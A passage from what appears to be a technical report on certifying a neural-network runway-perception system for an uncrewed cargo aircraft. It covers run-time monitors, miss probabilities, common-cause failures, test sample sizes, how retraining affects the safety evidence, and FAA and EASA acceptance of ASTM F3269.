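Conventional image processing avoids the network altogether. Suppose the software finds the runway's left and right edges as straight lines in the image. For a level camera at height *H* above a flat runway, the slope *s* of each line, measured as sideways distance per unit of vertical distance, depends on how far that edge is to the side of the aircraft. On the 24 m runway,

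*s*(left) = (−12 − *y*) / *H* and *s*(right) = (12 − *y*) / *H*

Adding and subtracting the two gives the offset and a check on the width:

*y* = −*H* [*s*(left) + *s*(right)] / 2 and *H* [*s*(right) − *s*(left)] = 24

From 50 m up on the centreline, the slopes are −0.24 and 0.24. From 12 m to the left at the same height, they are 0 and 0.48. The monitor can therefore distinguish the centred approach from the offset one even when the network reports zero for both. It can also reject a taxiway of a different width.

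Some camera faults have little effect on this method. If the mount turns one degree sideways, the whole image shifts but the slopes hardly change. A one-degree roll changes the slopes enough to produce an offset error of about 0.9 m at a height of 50 m and 1.7 m at 100 m.

Developers could develop this calculation to DAL A, but the software that finds the edges is harder to assure. Nobody could write requirements that covered every runway surface in every kind of light, either for conventional software or for a network. Developers could restrict the task to, for example, clean white edge lines on dark asphalt in daylight, and have the software report "no measurement" whenever it did not find a clear pair. At night it could look for edge lights, which are normally white on runways and blue on taxiways. Narrower conditions would make the software easier to assure, but more approaches would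 end in a go-around.

Collins's 2020 taxiing demonstration included a conventional vision monitor alongside GPS and inertial monitors. Cofer explains that the system predicted the aircraft's sideways error and could command it to slow down before commanding it to stop. Slowing shortened the stopping distance and gave both the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates. An aircraft on final approach cannot gain time this way, so its monitor would have to decide sooner.

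The failures came from networks that the team had deliberately trained badly, and the project's website, Assured Autonomy, also refers to a simulated defect. The test favoured a conventional monitor, because a gap in the network's training need not affect an edge detector, which has no training images. The afternoon shadow in NASA's simulations might be a harder test, since its outline is a strong edge that could mislead conventional software.

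Cofer also asks whether engineers can build monitors that are easier to verify than the learned component. Torens and colleagues point out that the published work gives few details of how the vision monitor checked its own video input. An applicant would need answers on both points before relying on the monitor.

### What the runway experiments measured

An assessor would want to know how many failures each monitor missed and how many good images it rejected. The experiments on locating a runway provide little of this information.

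| Experiment | Failures | Missed | False alarms | Were the conditions known to the designers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collins taxiing monitors | Injected, through restricted training | No count | No count | Yes, they chose the mismatch |
| Error predicted from the network's features | The network's own errors in simulated weather and light | No alarm tested; 9% of errors outside the wider range in familiar conditions | No alarm tested | Yes, though the model had not seen fog or evening light |
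| NASA monitor rules | Simulated light; injected dirt | No count | No count | Yes, the limits came from the same simulations |
| Runway-corner check | Injected 184 m shift | No rate; clear separation | No rate | Yes, they chose the fault |
| Protection levels | Calculated worst case for one wrong corner | 1.25% allowed, not measured | 1 in 100,000 allowed, not measured | Yes, they set all the conditions |
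| Predicted uncertainty in fog | Natural | Some, not counted | No count | They knew the fog differed from the training data |

The fog case is the only one with natural failures on a real approach, and there the predicted uncertainty was unreliable. One approach is not enough to estimate a miss probability, but the result counts against relying on predicted uncertainty alone. The injected failures show that a monitor can detect faults its designers anticipated. For the cargo aircraft, the applicant would need to test the monitor on failures the designers had not seen when they set the limits, from runways and weather they had not used.

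### The credit these results could support

None of these results supports the assured-data claim, which requires a limit on the network's error in the current image. Protection levels come closest because they give a figure in metres, but that figure depends on an unmeasured fault rate and assumes that corners fail separately.

The bounding claim also fails, because it requires the monitor to catch any dangerous output, and a consistent set of corners on the wrong strip could pass all three checks for unfamiliarity, uncertainty and shape. The reduced-DAL claim has the same gap, because Fenn and colleagues read current practice as requiring the monitor to detect every failure condition.

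Partial credit is more realistic. An applicant who has tested the network only in daylight on clean runways must show that those conditions hold on each approach, and some can be checked only from the images. A DAL A check for brightness, blur or a blocked lens could earn credit for enforcing one such condition, provided it can only trigger a go-around and never cancel one. The applicant would still need to justify each limit with tests on images not used to set it.

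A conventional edge finder could receive more credit if it proved accurate in narrow, stated conditions. It could then support the bounding claim for faults inside the network. But it would still share the network's camera, so a frozen image could cause errors in both and violate the FAA's rule against catastrophic single failures. Timestamps would detect some frozen images, but the applicant would have to show that some assured check detected every dangerous camera fault. At the remote cargo strip, where an undetected wrong offset might be classed as hazardous rather than catastrophic, the authority could accept a shared camera with a low enough failure rate.

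For the busier airport, the applicant could give the edge finder its own camera on a separate mount. The edge finder would then share neither a camera nor a network with the neural perception system, so it would be an independent source, although fog and low sun could still affect both cameras.

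## Calculating the risk reduction a monitor supports

Even a monitor with an independent source will miss some of the network's failures, and the proportion it misses determines how much safer it makes the aircraft. For one approach,

P(hazard) = P(network fails dangerously) × P(monitor stays silent, given that failure)

The second factor is the *miss probability*, the probability that the monitor misses a dangerous failure. A failure is dangerous if it would take the aircraft past its 10 m bound without intervention. Asaadi and colleagues similarly treat a network's error as a failure only when it exceeds a specified bound. A 12 m error on a single image barely moves the aircraft, so the calculation counts failed approaches rather than errors on individual images.

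Suppose the network fails dangerously on 1 approach in 1,000 and the monitor misses 1 failure in 1,000. The aircraft then leaves its bound undetected on 1 approach in a million. This is the total risk only if the go-around always works once triggered. If the go-around failed once in 1,000 attempts, the total risk would double.

A probability of one in a million per approach is too high for the cargo aircraft. If each flight lasts two hours and includes one approach, the rate is 5 × 10⁻⁷ per flight hour, which is five times the FAA's figure for a hazardous condition and 500 times its figure for a catastrophic one. Meeting the catastrophic figure with the same network would require a monitor with a miss probability of 2 in a million.

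### When one cause defeats both

Multiplying the network's failure probability by the monitor's miss probability gives the probability of an undetected failure only if the miss probability is measured on cases where the network has failed. Using the monitor's overall failure rate instead can make the estimate far too optimistic.

Suppose a tenth of the network's failures have a cause that also blinds the monitor, such as fog in front of two cameras. The monitor misses all of those and 1 in 1,000 of the rest:

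miss probability = 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.001 ≈ 0.1

The aircraft now leaves its bound undetected on about 1 approach in 10,000, a hundred times more often. Improving the monitor in clear air would not help, because the shared cause accounts for almost all of the risk.

| Share of network failures that also blind the monitor | Miss probability | Undetected hazard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 1 approach in 1,000,000 |
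| 1 in 1,000 | 0.2% | 1 in 500,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 1.1% | 1 in 91,000 |
| 1 in 10 | 10.1% | 1 in 9,900 |

The simple product is misleading if the same conditions make both components less reliable, even if they do not always fail together. In the next example, low sun ahead of the aircraft has this effect, but the two components' failures are independent within each column.

| | Low sun ahead | Other approaches | All approaches |
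|---|---|---|---|
| Share of approaches | 1% | 99% | 100% |
| Network fails | 5% | 0.05% | about 0.1% |
| Monitor would miss a failure | 5% | 0.05% | about 0.1% |
| Both | 0.25% | 0.000025% | about 0.0025% |

Averaged over all approaches, the network and the monitor each fail about once in 1,000. They fail together about once in 40,000 approaches, rather than the one in a million given by multiplying the averages, because half of the network's failures happen in low sun, where the monitor is weak. The monitor therefore misses about 2.5 per cent of the network's failures.

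Popov and Strigini (2010), in *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software*, warn against testing a monitor separately in each condition and then weighting the results by how common each condition is. Engineers should instead weight each result by the share of the network's failures that occur in that condition. The wrong weights can make the average too high or too low, so it is not a safe upper or lower limit.

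Popov and Strigini also observe that software engineers readily accept a checker as good practice but distrust claims that two full versions of a program fail independently. Assessing the pair poses the same difficulty in both cases. A monitor's probability of missing a failure depends on which failures the monitored component produces as well as on the monitor itself.

### How many failures a test needs

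If the monitor misses a fraction *m* of network failures, the chance that it catches *n* independent failures in a row is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that *m* is below 1 in 1,000, that chance must be no more than 0.05 when *m* is exactly 1 in 1,000. This requires a test with at least 2,995 failures and no misses. If the monitor misses one, the same claim requires about 4,700 failures in total.

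The monitor also has to perform much better than claimed to have a good chance of passing. One that misses exactly 1 failure in 1,000 would pass only 5 per cent of the time. To pass 95 per cent of the time, a monitor could miss no more than about 1 in 58,000.

The failures must also be independent and representative. If the network follows the same taxiway edge on 3,000 approaches to one airport, the test has repeated one failure 3,000 times. Identifying the failures the monitor missed requires a more accurate record of the aircraft's position, such as tracking from the ground.

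If the network fails once per 1,000 approaches, observing 3,000 natural failures would take about three million approaches. A fleet of 250 aircraft, each landing four times a day, would need about eight years to fly that many. The failures would also happen on real landings, with an unproven monitor as the only protection.

Three million approaches without a hazard would also demonstrate the one-in-a-million figure directly, without analysing the network and monitor separately. A better network would not reduce the number of approaches needed. If it failed once in 10,000 approaches, a monitor miss probability of 1 in 100 would be enough. Demonstrating that would take only 300 failures, but collecting them would still take three million approaches. Analysing the network and monitor separately saves testing only if engineers can produce failures faster than they occur naturally.

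The split also reduces confidence, because the network's own rate of dangerous failures must be tested too. About 3,000 representative approaches without such a failure would support a limit of 1 in 1,000 at 95 per cent confidence. Each of the two limits then has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, so the applicant can be only 90 per cent confident in their product.

### Injected failures as a substitute

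Engineers can produce thousands of failures quickly by adding errors to the network's output in simulation. They could run 3,000 approaches with varying offsets, drifts and frozen values, and count how many the monitor catches. This is a good way to find mistakes in the monitor's logic and timing. If the monitor misses a plausible injected failure, the designers have found a gap, however rare that failure may be in service.

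A perfect score is harder to interpret because injecting an error does not reproduce the conditions that might cause it. When engineers add 12 m to *ŷ* on a simulated clear day, the independent source still works normally. A natural 12 m error might occur in heavy rain that also degrades that source. The test therefore cannot detect the common causes that dominate the earlier examples.

According to Popov and Strigini, results from injected faults do not generally apply to natural ones. A monitor's *coverage*, the share of failures it catches, could in principle take any value between 0 and 1 under a different mix of faults or operating conditions. An assessor also cannot rely on fault-injection tests to rank monitors, since the monitor that performs best in service might score worst in them.

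They make an exception for radiation. Cosmic rays occasionally corrupt a computer's memory, and engineers can test for this faster by using a more intense beam. If the beam has the same mix of particles as cosmic rays and strikes the same places, it produces the same kinds of fault more often. Engineers must still check that a second fault does not occur before the computer has dealt with the first.

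The nearest equivalent for the cargo aircraft would be to fly, or faithfully simulate, many more approaches in difficult natural conditions and let the network fail on its own. In the low-sun example, it fails on 1 approach in 20, so 60,000 approaches would produce 3,000 failures. The engineers would then weight the result by the share of the network's failures in normal service that occur in low sun. This keeps the link between the network and the monitor, but it would still miss conditions that nobody anticipated, such as the resurfaced runway.

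### Backing a reliable channel with a possibly perfect one

Proof can replace some of this testing if the monitor is simple enough. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, developed the idea from work on the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain. The station's main protection system had about 100,000 lines of software, too many to claim it was free of faults, so it was required to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. A much simpler hard-wired system could also shut down the reactor.

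The simple channel is called *possibly perfect*, meaning that its design may never cause a critical failure, however long it operates. Nobody can be certain that it is perfect, so assessors give a probability that it is imperfect. A value of 1 in 1,000 means there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that at least one failure exists that the channel would miss. This differs from a miss probability of 1 in 1,000, which means that the channel misses an average of one failure in every thousand.

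If the complex channel A fails on a fraction *p*(A) of demands and the simple channel B is imperfect with probability *p*(B), then

P(system fails on a demand) ≤ *p*(A) × *p*(B)

The argument takes four steps:

1. The system fails only if both channels fail.
2. A perfect channel never fails, so B must be imperfect.
3. Assume the worst, that an imperfect B fails every time A does.
4. B's perfection or imperfection is a fixed property of its design, so it has no bearing on whether A fails on a particular demand. The two probabilities can therefore be multiplied.

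The last step would not work for two channels that are each merely reliable, because a difficult demand makes both more likely to fail, as low sun did. A perfect channel avoids this problem because it handles even difficult demands correctly.

The bound treats *p*(A) and *p*(B) as known, whereas assessors can only estimate them, and their doubts may be linked. If A fails in testing, for example, they may suspect that the developers misunderstood the requirements for both channels. Littlewood and Rushby put all such shared doubt into a separate term *C*, the probability of a fault common to both channels, and assume that the system then always fails:

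P(system fails on a demand) ≤ *C* + (1 − *C*) × *p*(A) × *p*(B)

Their example uses 10⁻⁵ for *C*, 10⁻³ for *p*(A) and 10⁻² for *p*(B). Adding *C* to the product of the other two gives about 2 × 10⁻⁵. If both channels improved to 10⁻⁴, their product would be 10⁻⁸, but *C* would keep the total just above 10⁻⁵. British nuclear regulators recommend claiming no less than 10⁻⁵ for common-cause faults. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, a later paper by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, extends the approach to a channel that is only "quasi-perfect".

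Evidence for perfection comes from a precise specification, mathematical proof that the software meets it, and failure-free testing. Littlewood and Rushby think assessors could credibly assign a channel with this evidence a probability of imperfection between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴, and argue that the record of the most rigorously developed flight software may eventually support much lower values. But one missed failure in the assessment tests disproves perfection. The applicant would then have to replace the channel or go back to measuring how often it misses failures.

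### Missed failures and spurious interventions

A monitored aircraft differs from a reactor protection system because the complex function operates continuously, and only the monitor can order an intervention. Littlewood and Rushby therefore use failure rates and treat the monitor's two kinds of error separately:

rate of missed failures ≤ *M*₁ + *F* × *P*₁

rate of spurious interventions ≤ *M*₂ + *S* × *P*₂

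*F* is how often the complex function fails. *P*₁ is the probability that the monitor is imperfect at catching failures, and *P*₂ is the probability that it is imperfect at avoiding false alarms. *S* is how often an imperfect monitor would intervene unnecessarily. *M*₁ and *M*₂ are the contributions from anything the complex function and the monitor share, such as a sensor. The total risk is the sum of each rate multiplied by the loss from that kind of error.

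A *P*₁ of 10⁻³ already reduces the first kind of error considerably. The limit on spurious interventions can be stricter, because the monitor itself causes them. If they are dangerous, *P*₂ may have to be as low as 10⁻⁶, unless tests can show that *S* is small too. Suppose the cargo aircraft makes an unnecessary go-around on 1 approach in 1,000, and 1 go-around in 100,000 ends in a catastrophic accident. That adds 10⁻⁸ per approach to the probability of a catastrophic accident, five times the catastrophic limit of 2 × 10⁻⁹ for a two-hour flight.

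Two airliner incidents show what the formulas leave out. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer that controlled fuel transfer could not send its commands. A separate unit monitored the fuel level, but the warning computer ignored its alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that the designers added this condition to avoid false alarms, but it made an independent monitor depend on the health of the system it was monitoring.

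In May 1997, the pilots of an Airbus A300 were trying to recover from a series of stalls when their flight displays went blank. A monitor had treated any roll rate above 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data and reset part of the electronics. The aircraft was rolling that fast. The monitor worked as designed, but a roll rate above that limit was a poor indicator of an electronic fault. An input manager that rejects offsets for changing too quickly could likewise reject correct ones in a violent gust.

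Littlewood and Rushby do not apply the concept of perfection to the property that a monitor checks, because sensors are fallible and a property may indicate danger well in some situations and badly in others. Engineers therefore have to measure how reliably the property indicates danger.

### Whether a network-fed monitor can be possibly perfect

A monitor that compares *ŷ* with 5 m is meant to keep the true offset within 10 m, but it is known to miss the steady +12 m error. Its probability of imperfection is therefore 1, even though developers could prove that its few lines of code make the comparison correctly. The bound becomes *p*(A) × 1, which is the failure rate of the network alone.

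An applicant might instead claim perfection only for the comparison and treat the network as a shared sensor. The network's failures then count toward *M*₁, which the monitor does not reduce. If the network and the steering controller each failed on 1 approach in 1,000, a perfect comparison would catch the controller's failures but miss the network's. Either way, the monitor does not reduce the risk from perception errors in its own input.

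A network's predicted uncertainty fails the test for the same reason. Airbus researchers found that it did not consistently rise when their runway network failed in fog. Detectors of unfamiliar images and conventional edge finders are at best reliable. An applicant who relies on one of these must measure its miss probability and do all the testing that involves.

A monitor with an independent source comes closer. Its software can be possibly perfect, but the source itself is a physical measurement that will occasionally be wrong by more than 1.5 m. If *q* is the chance that the source is wrong in this way when the network has failed, then

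P(hazard) ≤ *p*(A) × (*p*(B) + *q*)

Suppose *p*(A) and *p*(B) are both 1 in 1,000. If *q* is 1 in 100,000, the combined probability stays close to 1 in 1,000,000. If low sun or rain raises *q* to 1 in 100, the combined probability rises to about 1 in 90,000, however good the software is. The applicant can therefore use proof in place of much of the testing of the monitor's logic, but still has to show how the source behaves in the conditions where the network fails.

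### Why a new network can invalidate the old evidence

Developers will want to retrain the network as they collect more images. ASTM's redline of the 2021 edition lists among the benefits of RTA that developers can iterate rapidly on a design during and after certification, and can upgrade the complex function with as few changes to the approval as possible.

The promise is sound if the safety argument does not depend on the network's behaviour. A proof that the monitor catches every deviation, whatever the complex function does, also applies to the network's next version. A measured miss probability is an average over one network's failures, so it applies only to that network.

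| | Original network | Retrained network |
|---|---|---|
| Failures the monitor catches | 990 | 90 |
| Failures the monitor misses | 10 | 12 |
| Miss probability | 1% | about 12% |

Retraining has removed most of the failures that the monitor could detect, but added two per million approaches that it cannot. The network fails about a tenth as often, yet the aircraft is slightly less safe. An applicant who reused the old miss probability would predict one undetected failure per million approaches, when the actual number is 12.

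*Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) describes a search for this effect in a driving simulator. One neural network handled everything from perception to control. A separate safety monitor used lidar and conventional software to detect obstacles and brake. The team saved the network at five stages of training and tested each version in 2,400 scenarios, which combined 150 starting points, four levels of traffic and four random variations.

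The team first ran each trip without the monitor until the car crashed or arrived. They then replayed exactly the same trip with the monitor connected and allowed to brake during the last two seconds before a crash. Coverage was the share of crashes the monitor prevented, so a crash counted as a miss even when the monitor detected the obstacle but the car could not stop in time.

The table compares the second and fifth versions of the network. Crash rates are per kilometre.

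| | Second version | Fifth version |
|---|---|---|
| Normal traffic: crashes without the monitor | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Coverage | 76% | 57% |
| Crashes with the monitor | 0.120 | 0.125 |
| Twice as many vehicles: crashes without the monitor | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Coverage | 75% | 60% |
| Crashes with the monitor | 0.173 | 0.204 |

In normal traffic, further training cut the crash rate of the network alone by 42 per cent, but the complete car crashed slightly more often. With twice as many vehicles on the road, the network alone crashed 26 per cent less often after the training, but the complete car crashed 18 per cent more often. Reusing the monitor coverage measured on the second version would have underestimated the fifth version's crash rate by 39 per cent, averaged over all four traffic levels.

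The lidar monitor's coverage fell even though the monitor never changed and did not use the network's sensors. The network had learned to handle many of the situations that the monitor could also handle, so a larger share of the situations where the network still failed were difficult for both.

These numbers do not predict results on a real vehicle, because the simulated car crashed every few kilometres and the test design did not let the monitor cause accidents. Coverage also did not fall steadily; it rose slightly in normal traffic between the third and fourth versions. Terrosi and colleagues present the result as proof that the effect can occur, which is enough to rule out a safety argument that assumes it cannot.

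The cargo aircraft's monitor has the easier task of measuring one distance, and within its assumptions it triggers regardless of what caused the deviation. Retraining could still move the network's failures into weather where the source performs poorly, which would raise *q* without any change to the monitor. If the network's output became more erratic, the steering controller might also make the aircraft drift faster than the 2 m/s that the 5 m threshold allows for.

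According to Popov and Strigini, the only kind of change to a component that is guaranteed not to make the whole system worse is one that fixes some of the component's failures without introducing new ones. Developers can sometimes show this for a small correction to ordinary code. But retraining a neural network can change every weight, so an improvement on one runway gives no assurance that the network still works on another.

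### What to test again after an update

*Towards Safe World Models* (2026) uses the term *assurance renewal* for deciding whether an earlier safety claim still applies to a changed system, and treats this as separate from improving the system. For the cargo aircraft, the answer differs between parts of the case.

| Part of the case | After retraining the network |
|---|---|
| Code of the monitor, RTA switch and go-around | Stands, if their inputs, timing and hardware are unchanged |
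| The source's 1.5 m error limit | Stands in the conditions already approved |
| Maximum drift of 2 m/s | Check with the new network steering |
| 2 m tolerance between network and source | Recalculate from the new network's normal error |
| Limits on brightness or predicted uncertainty | Derive and test again |
| Network's failure rate | Measure again on representative approaches |
| Miss probability, including *q* | Measure again on the new network's failures |
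| Search for common causes | Repeat in every condition where the new network fails |

Developers should also keep a fixed set of past failures and run each new version on it. *Towards Safe World Models* recommends these frozen scenarios, along with gradual deployment and keeping an earlier version to return to. The set can show that an old failure has come back, but not how often new ones occur. Once developers have used an approach to train the network or choose between versions, they cannot count it as a representative test either.

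Changes elsewhere on the aircraft can also invalidate the monitor. In simulations in *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* (2026), a vehicle with an outdated safety shield collided with obstacles, mainly when its brakes were weaker or its mass greater than before. Updating the shield's parameters eliminated the collisions. With weaker brakes, the updated shield intervened more often.

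A heavier cargo load could have the same effect on the landing. Suppose it reduces the go-around's sideways deceleration from 0.8 to 0.6 m/s². An aircraft moving sideways at 2 m/s then needs 3.3 m to stop drifting instead of 2.5 m. With the old 5 m threshold, it could drift as far as 10.8 m from the centreline, outside its bound, so the designers would have to lower the threshold to about 4.2 m.

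Terrosi and colleagues conclude that the network and monitor need a joint quantitative assessment every time the network changes, which they recognise is much more work than assessing each separately. An applicant whose case depends on a measured miss probability would therefore save little by using F3269 for frequent updates. An applicant whose case relies mainly on proof and a well-characterised independent source would save more, because they could focus the new tests on the network's failures and how the source behaves when they occur.

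Service records can add to this evidence if they identify the network version used on each approach. Go-arounds reveal the failures that the monitor caught. To find those it missed, the operator also needs an independent measurement of where each aircraft touched down, for example from a camera beside the runway.

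## Getting an authority to accept the case

As of December 2026, neither the FAA nor EASA appears to have published a notice accepting F3269 as a means of compliance with any rule. An applicant can still use the standard, but has to propose it for a particular aircraft and agree with the authority on which requirements it will count towards.

Either authority could also have accepted F3269 for an individual project without the public knowing, because the papers from such projects are rarely released. Nagarajan and colleagues included an FAA employee, but an employee's work on a standard does not commit the agency to accepting it.

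### What an acceptance covers

When the FAA accepts a standard, it names the edition, the rule and any changes. For example, it accepted ASTM F3586-22, with additions, as one way to meet the requirements for drones that broadcast their identity. In its *Accepted Means of Compliance (MOC); Airworthiness Standards* (2025), the FAA accepted a set of ASTM standards for 65 sections of Part 23, the rule for small airplanes. It accepted only the listed editions, rewrote some of their paragraphs and told applicants to read every "shall" as "must".

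The FAA intends that set for traditional airplanes. It warns that the set may not cover unmanned airplanes and that their applicants may have to propose another means of compliance under section 23.2010. If the cargo aircraft were certified under Part 23, its applicant would probably have to do so.

In Europe, the closest official text is EASA's *Means of Compliance with Light-UAS.2510* (2024), which covers the equipment and systems of medium-risk drones. EASA uses another ASTM standard there, F3309-21, for simplified safety assessments, but does not list F3269 as a reference. However, EASA lets an applicant propose a different development assurance method for a project.

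An applicant's proposal should be as specific as an FAA notice. For the cargo aircraft, it would name F3269-21 and the system safety rules it is meant to satisfy, then fill the gaps in the standard:

- Requirement IM-003 needs a maximum disagreement between the network's offset and the independent source.
- Requirement RF-003 should oblige the recovery function to report when it has no output, instead of only recommending it.
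- A new requirement should keep the monitor's offset independent of the camera and the network.

### Agreeing on the evidence early

The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* encourages companies to involve the agency early in product development. The FAA handles machine-learning projects through *issue papers*, which record a technical question and the positions of the agency and the company until they agree. The agreed criteria can then become *special conditions*, extra rules for a design with novel features. The FAA hopes to draw general policy from several such projects, whereas EASA has started by writing general rules.

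Early agreement matters because the choice of monitor inputs affects the hardware. If the reviewer rejects a monitor that reads *ŷ*, the cargo aircraft needs another sensor, with its own power supply and wiring. Adding these after the aircraft is built costs much more than including them in the design.

The names of the documents differ between authorities, but the cargo aircraft's applicant would need roughly these:

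| Document | What it should settle |
|---|---|
| Concept of operations | Approved runways and weather, and whether a remote pilot can intervene |
| Functional hazard assessment | The effects of a lost offset and of a wrong one, graded separately |
| Issue paper or proposed means of compliance | The edition of F3269, the additions to it and the credit claimed |
| Development plan | The DAL of each component and the evidence that replaces low-level requirements for the network |
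| Common-cause analysis | Anything that could defeat both the network and the monitor |
| Design and installation appraisal | A block diagram, with an explanation of how the parts are independent |
| Flight manual | Operating limits, crew actions and pre-flight checks |

The first three should exist before the design is fixed. The applicant should also state in the issue paper which of the three claims it is making for the network: bounding, reduced DAL or assured data. Otherwise the authority might agree to "run-time assurance" with a different claim in mind.

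### European drone risk classes

European rules have a "specific" category for drone flights that are too risky for the basic rules but do not need full certification. Operators assess these flights with the *Specific Operations Risk Assessment* (SORA). It combines the risk to people on the ground with the risk of meeting other aircraft, and assigns a *specific assurance and integrity level* (SAIL) from I (lowest) to VI.

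The SAIL determines how much evidence the authority expects and who checks it. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA finalises means of compliance for SAIL III*, SAIL III requires a declaration, while at SAIL IV the designer needs a design verification report. EASA's 2024 document applies to SAIL IV, and its *Means of Compliance with Light-UAS.2510* (2025) applies to high-risk drones.

At SAIL IV, EASA uses the probability of losing control of the operation, which includes crashing, flying into an obstacle and leaving the approved airspace. SORA allows about 10⁻⁴ such losses per flight hour from all causes, and EASA assumes that technical failures may account for about 10⁻⁵ per flight hour. No more than one in 100 of all such losses should kill anyone, which gives a fatality rate of about 10⁻⁶ per flight hour.

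The cargo aircraft at a busy airport probably doesn't belong in this class, because a wrong offset could make it collide with an occupied passenger aircraft. The remote cargo strip is a better fit. The comparison below assumes, as in the earlier example, two-hour flights with one approach each, a network that fails dangerously on 1 approach in 1,000, and a monitor that misses 1 failure in 1,000 when nothing blinds it.

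| Monitor's offset | Undetected failures per flight hour | Compared with the 10⁻⁵ limit |
|---|---|---|
| Independent source, no shared causes | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | One-twentieth |
| Independent source, but a tenth of network failures also blind it | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | Five times |
| The network's own estimate | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | Fifty times |

The limit covers every technical failure on the aircraft, so even the first design would use up 5 per cent of it on perception alone. EASA requires a calculation like this only if the qualitative assessment is inconclusive. For a network with no accepted failure rate, a reviewer could well find the assessment inconclusive.

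EASA's definition also affects the choice of recovery function, because it counts the use of a parachute or flight termination system as a loss of control, even when the activation was justified. A monitor that caught every network failure and released a parachute would leave the loss-of-control rate at 5 × 10⁻⁴ per flight hour, the same as with no monitor. The parachute would reduce the harm from each loss of control, and the applicant could get credit for that separately through a lower SAIL. A successful go-around keeps the aircraft under control, so it can reduce the loss-of-control rate.

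### Credit for architecture at SAIL IV

EASA accepts the DAL C objectives as a means of compliance for development assurance at SAIL IV, and adds that less stringent objectives may also be acceptable. For individual software and electronic hardware items, it asks for this assurance only if a development error could lead "directly" to a loss of control, meaning without any other failure.

EASA requires no development assurance for the item that contains the error if another, sufficiently independent item can prevent the loss of control. This is close to F3269's treatment of the complex function, and less strict than the DAL C minimum that Fenn and colleagues derived for a function inside a DAL A system. In its replies to comments on the document, EASA confirmed that it still expects development assurance for the system as a whole. The applicant would therefore have to write and validate requirements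 for the camera landing system even if the network needed no DAL evidence of its own.

If the monitor on the cargo aircraft reads *ŷ*, a wrong offset alone leads to a loss of control. The network's errors are then direct, and its developers would need the assurance evidence they cannot produce. If the monitor reads an independent source instead, the aircraft is lost only if the monitor or that source also fails, so the network's errors are no longer direct.

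However, EASA excludes artificial intelligence from this means of compliance and says AI may need its own demonstration. An applicant can model a proposal on the argument about direct errors, but cannot claim that EASA has already accepted that argument for a neural network.

For catastrophic conditions, EASA gives a minimum list of what to check between a component and whatever contains its failure:

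- common hardware
- common software
- a common power source
- common input data or external services, such as satellite navigation.

The applicant must also consider hazards specific to the operation, such as snow, ice and electromagnetic interference. A monitor that takes its offset from the network fails the check for common input data, and a monitor with its own software but the same camera fails at least the check for common hardware. The list also covers recovery. If the aircraft relied on satellite navigation both to monitor the landing and to find a diversion airport, jamming could disable both functions.

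EASA is stricter about failures that disable a protection already counted in the risk assessment. At SAIL IV, it normally classes a loss of control as hazardous. But if the operator has lowered the ground risk by fitting a parachute, EASA classes losing control and the parachute together as catastrophic, and no single failure may cause that. If the parachute opened only when the network reported a dangerous offset, a single network failure could both cause a crash and keep the parachute closed.

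### FAA policy on learned functions

The FAA expects its existing performance-based rules to be adequate for networks that stop learning before they enter service. These rules require a system to perform its intended function and the designer to reduce the risk from its failures to an acceptable level. The usual safety assessment still determines the DAL. The FAA's difficulty is with the evidence, because it considers existing software guidance inadequate for learned functions.

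The FAA treats systems that keep learning in flight as a lower priority and a research topic. Developers may record data in service and use it to train a new version, but each new version has to go through safety assurance. The FAA makes no exception for a network paired with a run-time monitor. It acknowledges that this requirement limits how often developers can update a system, and it wants future methods to match the amount of assurance work to the size of the change.

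For small uncrewed aircraft, the FAA says DAL D may be appropriate even for systems that could lead to loss of control. At DAL D, the network would need no low-level requirements. The FAA does not say how small the aircraft must be, so the applicant for the cargo aircraft would have to ask the agency.

In the roadmap, the FAA lists run-time assurance as a research subject and does not offer credit for it. It asks whether the designers built the evaluation model correctly, why the secondary system is only a backup if it can guarantee safe performance, and how confident anyone can be in that guarantee.

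The second question resembles the objection that Jha and colleagues raised about monitors with their own perception. The cargo aircraft's recovery function cannot replace the network because a go-around does not land the aircraft. To justify keeping the network when an independent source is available, the applicant would need flight data showing that the source's readings are too unsteady for steering, or some other reason.

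The roadmap also set target dates for more specific policy: drafts of a policy statement and a memo for applicants by the end of 2024, and position papers on particular uses of machine learning in early 2026. It gave no date for advisory circulars. The FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* page listed no drafts in late September 2026, but the agency may already have issued some of these papers. An applicant should ask for the current versions at the first meeting.

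More recent research has not settled the matter. The FAA report *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) assessed run-time assurance as one way to reduce the risk from machine learning, but still recommended new standards and certification processes specific to AI.

### Starting with a smaller role

The FAA wants applicants to begin with functions whose failure has minor effects and to move to more critical ones as they gain experience. The cargo aircraft could start by landing with another approved system while the network only records its estimates. The network would need no credit for safety, because nothing on the aircraft would act on its output.

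These flights would record the network's natural failures and what the independent source measured during each one, which is the evidence hardest to get any other way. The operator could collect this evidence without relying on an unproven monitor for protection. The applicant could then ask for approval to let the network steer, first at remote strips in good weather.

Such records provide only limited support for a case. At SAIL IV, EASA accepts service history only if the applicant owns the fleet's data or has an agreement to use it, and if the design and operating conditions are closely similar. A retrained network might not be similar enough. The recorded approaches would also follow the paths flown by the other landing system. Once the network steers, its errors affect the camera's position for the next image, so the applicant would still have to test the complete loop.

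### Rules and standards still in progress

The FAA's proposed Part 108 would create a framework for routine drone flights beyond the operator's line of sight. Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that the White House had been reviewing the final version since 10 July and was still reviewing it on 3 December, four days before the legal deadline. Until the FAA publishes the rule, applicants cannot know its final requirements or which standards the agency will accept for meeting them.

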